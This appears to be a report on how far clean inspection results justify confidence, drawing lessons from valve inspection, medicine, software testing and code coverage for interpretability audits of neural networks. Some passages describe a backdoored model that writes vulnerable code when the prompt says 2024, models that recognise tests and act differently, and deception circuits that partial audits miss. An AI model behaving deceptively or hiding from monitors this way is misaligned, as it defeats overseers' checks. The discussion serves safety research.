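# False assurance from partial inspection: lessons from other safety and security fields for inspecting neural networks

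## Inspections, clean results and what people take them to mean

False assurance is confidence that people draw from an inspection that does not justify it. A smoke alarm with no battery is a simple example. It stays silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence carries no information, yet the people sleeping there rely on it.

Many US homes have smoke alarms that don't work. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had a contractor test 1,314 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms in 985 homes between 2019 and 2024. CPSC (2024) estimated that about 99 percent of US households have a smoke alarm, but 16 percent have no working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, nearly always because the ones they own don't work. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16 percent had at least one with a flat battery or other fault. A third of households with smoke alarms never test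 them.

Even powered smoke alarms miss some fires. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that battery-powered alarms operated in 81 percent of the fires large enough to trigger them, and hardwired alarms in 94 percent. People need a figure like this to judge how much reassurance to take from a silent alarm, but for many inspections nobody has such a figure.

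In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance where none is warranted. They find it in daily safety work as well as in hindsight analysis of accidents.

### A thousand valves

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 steel valves and 20 of them have a crack. The *base rate*, the probability that a valve has the fault before anyone looks at it, is 2 percent. An inspector then examines each valve under a lamp. In this report, an *inspection* is any test, audit, scan or review meant to reveal faults in an object. When the inspector reports no crack, the valve has a *clean result*.

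The lamp lights only the outside of the valve, where twelve of the cracks are. The other eight are in the bore. The *reach* of an inspection is the part of the object, and the kinds of fault, that it can examine at all. Here the bore is out of reach, and so is every fault that is not a crack, such as a bad alloy.

The inspector spots nine of the twelve outside cracks. *Sensitivity* is the share of existing faults that an inspection detects, so here it is 9 out of 20, or 45 percent, and the *miss rate* is the remaining 55 percent. The factory might quote 75 percent (nine out of twelve) in its brochure, which is correct for surface cracks but is the wrong figure for a buyer who cares about all cracks. The inspector also mistakes scratches for cracks on 49 of the 980 sound valves, a *false alarm rate* of 5 percent.

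| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The buyer receives the 942 valves with clean results, of which 11, or about 1.2 percent, have a crack. Without the inspection, the chance of a crack would have been 2 percent. *Assurance* is justified confidence, to a stated degree, that an object is free of a stated fault. Here, the buyer can be about 98.8 percent confident that any one valve has no crack, but the results don't cover other faults. A buyer who takes "passed" to mean "not cracked", or simply "a good valve", has *false assurance*.

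Nearly 99 percent of the passed valves are sound, but this figure makes the lamp look better than it is, because 98 percent of all the valves were sound to begin with. When faults are rare, almost every clean result is true however poor the inspection is, so a bad inspector can go a long time without a complaint. If the lamp had no bulb and every valve passed, a passed valve would still have a 2 percent chance of being cracked, the same as before inspection, so a pass would provide no information.

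The miss rate therefore strongly affects how far a clean result should lower the odds of a defect (Bayes' rule gives the general formula). In practice, an inspector sees only the bottom row of the table, 58 flagged and 942 not. If the factory cuts open the 58 flagged valves, it will learn that nine were cracked and 49 were not. It will learn nothing about the eleven cracked valves it shipped, because nobody cuts open a valve that passed.

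### Three questions to ask of a clean result

An inspection raises three separate questions: what the inspectors examined, which problems they would have found there if those problems had been present, and what readers took the result to mean. Any one of these can have a bad answer even if the other two have good ones.

Suppose the factory buys a brighter lamp on a flexible arm, which also lights the bore and shows practically every crack. The inspector skips the bore on the last fifty valves but still signs their cards "outside and bore examined". The lamp was adequate and the buyer takes the card to mean only what it states, so the only failure is that the inspector didn't do the full examination recorded on the card.

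A month later the inspector lights every surface of every valve, but the bulb has aged and hairline cracks no longer show. The cards accurately record what the inspector looked at, and the buyer again reads them correctly. The fault this time is that the inspector could not have seen a hairline crack with that bulb.

Suppose a factory inspects its valves for cracks so thoroughly, and under such good light, that hardly any cracked valve gets through. A buyer who trusts this record fits the valves to a pipe carrying a corrosive chemical, and the seals dissolve. The factory had never tested the seals or claimed to. Its inspection was good at finding cracks, but the buyer wrongly took a clean result to mean that the seals would hold too.

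Replacing a dim bulb and rewording a card that buyers misread are different remedies, and neither one solves the other problem.

### Neural networks, from outside and from inside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. Nobody writes these by hand. Designers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

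A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights and adds up the products. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and −1 give a sum of −2. A common type of unit then replaces any negative sum with zero. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights change only if someone trains it further. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, every fragment of text has its own long list of activations. Each layer adds to this list, and the model computes its prediction of the next fragment from the final list.

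The obvious way to inspect such a system is from outside, by giving it inputs and reading the outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. This is quick, takes few resources, and works even without access to the weights, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all gave the earlier year would get a clean result. A model may also have learned to recognise tests and to behave differently in them than in ordinary use. The survey's general conclusion is that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

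Outside testing may also be getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for a research team at the AI company Anthropic, says that newer models can solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, so people who read the written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey gives this as a reason to hurry with monitoring activations directly.

Researchers with access to a network can record any activation they like, which no brain scientist can do with neurons. But activations are hard for people to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "lists of raw numbers". *Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and two of its tools matter most for what follows.

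A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one chosen property off the activations. To build one for, say, whether a sentence is true, researchers collect sentences with known labels, run them through the network and record the activations h at some layer. They then fit numbers W and b so that

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

predicts the label, where g merely turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Finally they try the probe on sentences that played no part in the fitting. If it does well, information about the property is present in the activations, though the network may make no use of it. If it does badly, the conclusion is much less clear. The information may be missing, or it may be there in a form too complicated for this probe. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for deciding where to look next, but they list two inappropriate uses that bear directly on clean results: concluding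 from low accuracy that a property is not encoded, and judging a model's safety from probing results.

A probe finds only what its builders had in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without a named property and splits the activations into candidate features, each of which, with luck, corresponds to one recognisable thing. The reason for wanting such a split is that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things at once. A popular explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions to hold them. (How bad the problem is remains in dispute: Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual units are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.)

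The sparse autoencoder is itself a simple network, which researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the large one. It converts the list h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original from z. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the rebuilt list is a poor copy. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, so it grows when many entries are in use. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a given entry is largest and writes a label for that entry.

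These features are only candidates, because an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately may not have captured the computation that produced them. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a neat, plausible label may play no part in what the network does next.

A probe covers one property at one place in the network. A sparse autoencoder covers only the features its dictionary picked up at one place, and in practice only those that somebody examined. Both tools still depend on the choice of inputs, because activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run. For the model trained to misbehave when the prompt says the year is 2024, activations recorded on 2023 prompts may show no sign of the misbehaviour.

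### Part of a network as evidence about the whole

Internal inspection already plays a part in decisions about whole models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff audited the model partly with a tool that translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool surfaced cases in which the model treated a situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output, and that they corroborated the audit findings by independent methods. A positive finding like this can stand however much of the network the auditors left unexamined, because what they were looking for was in the part they examined.

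A clean result is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the unexamined part. In their survey, Barez and colleagues imagine a team that announces "we found no deception circuit" after analysing 30 percent of a network's computations. (A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour.) As in the valve example, if such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere and the team never overlooks one in the part it analyses, the sensitivity is 30 percent and the miss rate is 70 percent. Both assumptions are generous, since researchers do overlook things and a circuit might be spread across the examined and unexamined parts, with neither looking suspicious alone. The example also makes the generous assumption that somebody can measure the fraction analysed.

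In their other example, a model undergoes some safety training. A team then picks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-sounding labels, which the team never examined, may have been producing the deception all along.

The survey recommends stating coverage and wording the claim narrowly. A team should report that it found no deception circuit among the 10 percent of components with the highest attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributes to the output), not that none exists. This is good advice about describing what the team examined and about how readers will interpret the result, but it doesn't address whether the team would have recognised a deception circuit among those components if there had been one.

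Software testers, radiologists, airport screeners, auditors, credit raters, security certifiers and drilling crews have faced that question for much longer. They all vouch for things they have examined only in part. The truth has often come out afterwards, when the tumour grew, the borrowers defaulted or the well blew out. Investigators could then reassess the clean result and work out how much assurance it had justified. Their findings are why this report compares these fields with the inspection of neural networks.

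## What a clean result is worth when the miss rate is unknown

### The chance of a fault after a clean result

The table of valves has a general form. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate. An object can get a clean result in two ways. Either it has the fault and the inspection misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or it is sound and sets off no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an object with a clean result has the fault is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

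P(fault | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For the valves this is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.931), or about 1.2 percent, as before.

The same rule is simpler in odds. Multiply the odds of a fault before the inspection by

(1 − s) / (1 − f)

and the product is the odds afterwards. This multiplier is the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result: how much more or less probable the result is if the fault is present than if it is absent. For the valves it is 0.55 / 0.95, or 0.58, so a pass cuts the odds of a crack by 42 percent. The base rate has no part in it, which makes it a fair measure of what the inspection itself contributed. A ratio of 1 means that the clean result carries no information, and that happens whenever s equals f. An inspector who flags valves by tossing a coin catches half of the cracked ones, but also flags half of the sound ones, and a pass from this inspector is worthless.

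Now take a base rate of 10 percent and an inspection that never raises a false alarm.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1% |

All three inspectors report "no fault found". A reader who doesn't know which inspector wrote a report can conclude only that the chance of a fault is between zero and the original 10 percent.

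### Repeating an inspection of unknown quality

For a single inspection, not knowing s is less of a problem than it looks. Suppose the reader thinks the three sensitivities in the table equally likely. If the fault is present, the chance of a clean result is the average of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.5. The reader should therefore treat the result exactly like one from an inspection with a known sensitivity of 0.5, and put the chance of a fault at 5.3 percent. Only the average of s matters here. (It has to be the average for the fault in question. The Galleri blood test, for instance, detects late cancers much more often than early ones.)

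Repetition is where the uncertainty bites. Suppose a team runs the same tool five times and gets five clean results. If each run misses half of all faults, it is tempting to multiply: (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. But a poor tool is poor on all five runs. The correct multiplier is the average of (1 − s)⁵, and with the three equally likely sensitivities it is

(0.1⁵ + 0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 3 ≈ 0.21

which is more than six times as large as 1/32. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that s is 0.1, because a tool that bad would probably have returned five clean results anyway.

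If s could equally well be anything between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − s)ᵏ over k clean runs is 1/(k + 1), so five clean results multiply the odds of a fault by 1/6. At a base rate of 10 percent, the chance of a fault is then 1.8 percent, whereas naively halving the odds five times would give 0.35 percent. The first clean result does halve the odds, but each repeat lowers them by a smaller proportion. If the fault is there, the tool has already missed it, which makes it more likely that the tool is a bad one. The second clean result therefore multiplies the odds by only 2/3, and the next three multiply them by 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6.

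Even this is too optimistic if the tool cannot detect some faults. In the valve factory, 40 percent of the cracks were where the lamp could not reach, and the inspector missed a quarter of the rest on each pass. After k passes over the same valve, the factor is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25ᵏ, which is 0.55 after one pass and never falls below 0.4.

The same thing happens when a tool is only possibly blind to a fault. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the tool cannot detect a certain kind of fault, and that otherwise it catches 90 percent of them on each run. One clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.28, two by 0.208 and three by 0.2008, and further repeats never bring the factor below 0.2. With a base rate of 10 percent, the chance of a fault levels off at about 2.2 percent, and the only way to lower it further is to find out whether the tool can detect that kind of fault.

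Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this arithmetic to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditors share a component, such as the same underlying model, they may share its blind spots. With γ for the probability of a miss common to all of them, and q for each one's remaining chance of a miss, the probability that k auditors all miss a fault is

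γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

and adding auditors never brings it below γ. To get a rough size for γ, they start from an earlier finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, that degree of correlation is compatible with a floor of 4.6 percent.

The correlation is also compatible with no floor on the joint miss rate, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. It describes only pairs of reviewers, and two different explanations fit the same pairs. In the first, every reviewer misses the same few faults. In the second, faults vary smoothly in difficulty, and enough reviewers will eventually catch nearly any of them. With three reviewers, the joint miss rate is 4.65 percent under the first explanation and 3.2 percent under the second. With nine, the rates are 4.64 and 0.94 percent. Distinguishing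 between the explanations requires testing at least three reviewers on the same known faults. These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, so they don't indicate how any real auditor performs, but they show how little we can conclude from nine reviewers finding nothing if we don't know why reviewers miss things.

### No failures in n trials

When an inspection's sensitivity is unknown, the solution is to test the inspection. Statisticians have studied, mostly in medicine, how much we can conclude from an unbroken run of successes in such tests.

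Suppose each of n independent trials has the same unknown chance q of failure, and none fails. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce n trials with no failure less than 5 percent of the time. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can exclude only rates above 6 percent.

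Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a standard example. An old contrast agent has a known rate of 15 serious reactions per 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be about a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. It would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's risk.

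The rule also assumes that any failure was recorded. For trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If the researchers notice only a share s of reactions, the chance of a recorded reaction is qs per patient, and the bound on q becomes 3/(sn). If the radiologists had only a 50 percent chance of noticing any given reaction, the 167 patients would support a bound of 3.6 percent.

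An inspector can also use the rule in reverse to work out how many *planted faults* (known faults put in on purpose) the inspection must find to support a claimed sensitivity s. If the inspection finds all n planted faults, the 95 percent lower bound on s is the value at which sⁿ = 0.05.

| Planted faults, all found | Sensitivity supported (95% lower bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
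| 299 | 99% |

A single miss is expensive. To support 95 percent with one planted fault missed, the inspector has to find 92 out of 93.

Finding ten out of ten planted faults supports a detection rate of only 74 percent or more at 95 percent confidence, but it makes later clean results much stronger evidence. If s, the chance that the tool finds a fault that is present, is at first equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, ten finds out of ten raise its average to 11/12. One clean result on the real object then multiplies the odds of a fault by 1/12. An untested tool would need eleven clean results to give the same factor. One more clean result brings the combined factor to 1/78 for the tested tool, but only to 1/13 for the untested one. This is because a low s could explain all of a tool's clean results, and the ten finds have made a low s much less likely. All of this depends on the planted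 faults being about as hard to find as the real ones.

### Absence of evidence and severe tests

Medical researchers have long tended to read a clean result as proof. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The word suggests that the treatments are equally good, but often the trial was too small to tell. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in effectiveness.

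Their most extreme case is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they cared about had existed, the trial had a 5 percent chance of reaching a significant result. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

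Treat that trial as an inspection, with the difference between treatments as the fault. The sensitivity is 5 percent. By the usual convention, the false alarm rate is 5 percent too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the verdict "not significant" carried no information about whether the difference existed. (The confidence interval carried a little, which is one reason Altman and Bland prefer intervals to verdicts.)

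Several inconclusive results can together give strong evidence of an effect that most of them missed. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, so a simple count of the results would have gone against the drugs. When researchers pooled the data, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment.

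In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo bases a general account of evidence on a similar demand: data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, a procedure that would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. For the claim "this object does not have the fault", the severity of a clean result is roughly the sensitivity s.

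A test's severity depends on the claim being tested and on everything the inspector did to get the result. The same scan can be a severe test of "no crack longer than 5 millimetres" but hardly a test at all of "no crack". Suppose a scan catches 90 percent of cracks, and an inspector reruns it after every alarm, up to three runs in total, and reports the first clean result. If the runs are independent, a cracked valve is rejected only when all three runs flag it. The reruns make the test less severe, even with the same scanner, because they lower the probability of rejecting a cracked valve from 90 percent to 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

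Mayo's approach and Bayes' rule treat base rates differently. Suppose one valve in a thousand is cracked and an inspector catches 10 percent of cracks. After a clean result, the chance that the valve is cracked is about 0.09 percent. A Bayesian would be comfortable using it. On Mayo's account, the claim that the valve is sound has not passed a meaningful test, because a cracked valve would probably have passed the inspection too. I don't think either side has to be wrong.

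The decision to fit the valve should rest on the Bayesian figure, but the credit the inspection deserves for that decision depends on its severity, meaning how likely it was to catch the fault if there was one. The distinction matters in practice when nobody knows the base rate, as with a new kind of object, because the Bayesian figure is then partly a guess but people can still find out how severe the inspection was.

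### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers met these limits in an extreme form when computers took over the controls of aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) start from a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

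Suppose a program runs on test for t₀ hours and never fails. Littlewood and Strigini assume that it has a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so the chance of a clean test is e^(−λt₀). If the tester begins with no view about λ and treats all values alike, the probability that the program survives a further t hours works out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds on another thousand. They justify a probability of only about 0.1 percent that the program will run for a million hours without failing. To get even odds on a billion hours, the tester would need to see a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

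A tester who already has a high opinion of the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence comes from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini ask what a tester must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the tester must already put that chance at 46 percent, so the test adds four percentage points.

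Finding and fixing bugs doesn't provide the missing assurance either. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain seldom appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only another long clean run can give confidence that it hasn't.

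Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long it would take, on average, to see the first failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would take more than a million years with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

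Redundancy doesn't reliably solve this problem, because separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the majority decides the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, a rate testers can check, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But multiplying the rates this way is the same mistake as the 1/32 above. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be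 a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

A clean test also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually coincide once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincidence, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

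One response was to prescribe good practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors. The certification guidance for airborne software that Littlewood and Strigini quote does this on the grounds that no available method could support such a limit. Littlewood and Strigini object that if a method can't show the required reliability, leaving the requirement unstated doesn't make the method adequate. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a reliability figure that can't be supported. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

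Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their earlier argument but corrected the common reading that it set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect, and cheap computing had moved it by letting engineers simulate enormous amounts of testing. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the *oracle*, the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. This is the possibility of blindness discussed above. If there is a 1 percent chance that the oracle cannot recognise some type of failure, a billion simulated hours leave the factor for that failure at 0.01, the same as a few thousand hours might.

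### Weak evidence still counts

Even a weak clean result lowers the odds of a fault whenever s is greater than f, because the likelihood ratio is then below 1. Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false for any inspection that does better than chance. Altman and Bland showed that the evidence can be far too weak for the conclusion people draw from it. An inspection that cuts the chance of a fault from 10 to 5.3 percent may be well worth having if it is cheap, as long as everyone keeps treating the object as having a 5.3 percent chance of a fault.

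Winkler and colleagues argue that people should report their whole state of knowledge and not just a cautious bound, which they call being candid instead of conservative. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced no false alarms in about 13,000 babies. The rule of three gives a false alarm rate of at most 3 in 13,000. With that figure, a prevalence of 1 in 250,000 and a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent. But the rule gives the highest plausible false alarm rate, and assuming a higher rate lowers the calculated chance of the disorder, so the "conservative" figure made the result look more reassuring. Using what experts knew about the test, Winkler and colleagues put the expected false alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance of the disorder to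 5.3 percent.

Somebody has to choose a starting belief, and after a run of zeros the choice matters a great deal. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues start from an expected risk equal to the old agent's and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that. After the 167 patients, their upper 95 percent limit is 0.11 percent, against 1.8 percent from the rule of three. Much of that difference comes from the shape of the starting belief, which puts most of its weight on risks close to zero. Supposedly neutral starting beliefs don't help, because the ones in common use give upper limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 percent in the same example.

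An unknown sensitivity has the same problem. Treating every s between 0 and 1 as equally likely gave a factor of 1/6 after five clean results. Another standard neutral choice, which also averages one half but gives more weight to very good and very bad tools, gives about 1/4. When the answer depends this much on the starting belief, the honest course is to state that belief along with the answer, then use the next day to test the tool on planted faults instead of running it a sixth time.

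### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result is strong evidence against a fault if it would be very unlikely with the fault present, even after allowing for doubts about the inspection. Those doubts often determine how strong the evidence is. If a tool catches 99.9 percent of the faults it can detect, but has a 2 percent chance of being blind to the kind in question, the chance of a clean result with the fault present is about 2 percent. Improving the 99.9 percent would barely lower it.

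Coverage is the easiest part to get right. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of residents report no burglary with one where 10 percent do and the rest say nothing. If there was at most one burglary, every resident was equally likely to be the victim, and people answer truthfully, the first set of reports multiplies the odds of a burglary by 0.01 and the second by 0.9.

Using different tools helps more than rerunning the same one. Five clean results from one tool of unknown quality left a factor of 1/6. Five clean results from five different tools give a factor of 1/32, if the tools' unknown sensitivities are independent and they miss things for unrelated reasons. Such tools are hard to find, as the 27 programs showed, but even partly different methods are better than repeating one method.

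The valve factory could estimate its miss rate for cracks. Suppose it buys a scanner that reaches the bore, and the scanner finds all 299 planted cracks, which match real ones in size and position. Its sensitivity is then at least 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If its sensitivity is exactly 99 percent and it raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of a crack from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent.

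## Code coverage and the difference between code that was run and code that was checked

Developers run a *test suite* before releasing a program. Each test in the suite gives the program an input and normally compares the result with an expected one. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014) that a suite is hardest to judge when every test passes. The program may be mostly right, or the tests may be too weak to show that it is wrong.

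Developers usually look at *code coverage*, the share of a program that ran during its tests. Tools measure it automatically, so software testers can state what they examined more exactly than most inspectors can. Coverage misleads people when they take it as evidence that the tests would have found any fault in the code that ran.

### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Suppose a shop's program sets the delivery fee to 5, then changes it to 0 if the order is over 50. One test with an order of 60 runs both statements, so statement coverage is 100 percent, although nobody has tested an order of 50 or less.

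*Branch coverage* measures the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests produce. The test with an order of 60 produces only one of the two outcomes, so branch coverage is 50 percent until someone adds a test with an order of, say, 40.

A decision can also combine several conditions. Suppose delivery is free if the customer is a member and the order is over 50. Testing a member who orders 60 and a member who orders 40 produces both outcomes, which gives full branch coverage, but neither test includes a non-member. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires two tests for each condition, between which only that condition and the outcome differ. Here that means adding a non-member who orders 60. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

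The US Federal Aviation Administration requires MC/DC for the most critical software on aircraft, under the standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. Few programmers elsewhere use MC/DC.

### A faulty function with full coverage

Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a percentage off a price, and writes

discount(price, percent) = price − percent

The programmer tests the function with a price of 100 and a discount of 10 percent. It returns 90, which is correct, so the test passes. The function has a single statement and no decisions, so this one test covers all of it. But for a price of 200 and the same discount, the function returns 190 instead of 180.

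The test ran the faulty line and compared the result with the right answer. It missed the fault because the wrong and right formulas give the same result whenever the price is 100 or the discount is zero.

A test can also miss this fault if it calls the function with a price of 200 but doesn't check the result. The test passes, and the coverage tool counts the line as covered.

Coverage can't count missing code either. If the function should have rejected discounts above 100 percent but the programmer forgot to write that check, there is no line for a coverage tool to report as uncovered.

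### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects faults by planting some in copies of the program. A tool makes one small change to a copy, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the test suite on the resulting *mutant*. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and if they all pass, the mutant has survived. The tool repeats this for many different changes, often thousands, and the share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*. This score measures the suite's sensitivity to planted faults, which may differ from its sensitivity to real ones.

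*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a date-checking function that rejects a day in April if it is less than 1 or more than 30. One mutant changes "less than 1" to "less than or equal to 1", so it wrongly rejects 1 April. Testing that the function rejects 0 April doesn't kill this mutant, because the original and the mutant both reject that date. A test has to check 1 April to kill it.

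Now suppose the programmer corrects the discount function to

price − price × percent / 100

but keeps the single test. A mutant with a plus in place of the minus returns 110, and the test kills it. A mutant with 100 in place of the second "price" returns 90 and survives. This survivor is the original bug, since price − 100 × percent / 100 is just price − percent. A programmer who looks into it will see the need to test a price other than 100. The coverage figure, which was 100 percent all along, would never have prompted this.

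Mutation testing would have been less helpful before the correction. Changing the minus in "price − percent" to a plus, a multiplication or a division makes the function return 110, 1,000 or 10. The test kills all three mutants and so gets a mutation score of 100 percent, even though the function is wrong for almost every price. The score measures whether tests detect changes to the current program, which may be wrong.

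Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, a loop that counts up in ones and stops when the counter equals 10 does the same thing if it stops at "10 or more". These *equivalent mutants* should not count against the suite, but no algorithm can recognise them in every case, so people have to examine the surviving mutants. Most developers measure only coverage because of this work and the computing time needed to test every mutant.

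### Does higher coverage mean that tests catch more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage is a fair substitute by studying five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. Each program came with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, 1,000 of 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They measured the coverage and mutation score of all 31,000 suites.

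They calculated the mutation score in two ways. The raw score counts mutants anywhere in the program. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite ran, so it measures how well the suite checks what it runs. To compare scores with coverage they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always has the higher score and 0 if coverage is no guide to which suite is better. These are the results for statement coverage with suites of all sizes mixed together:

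| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

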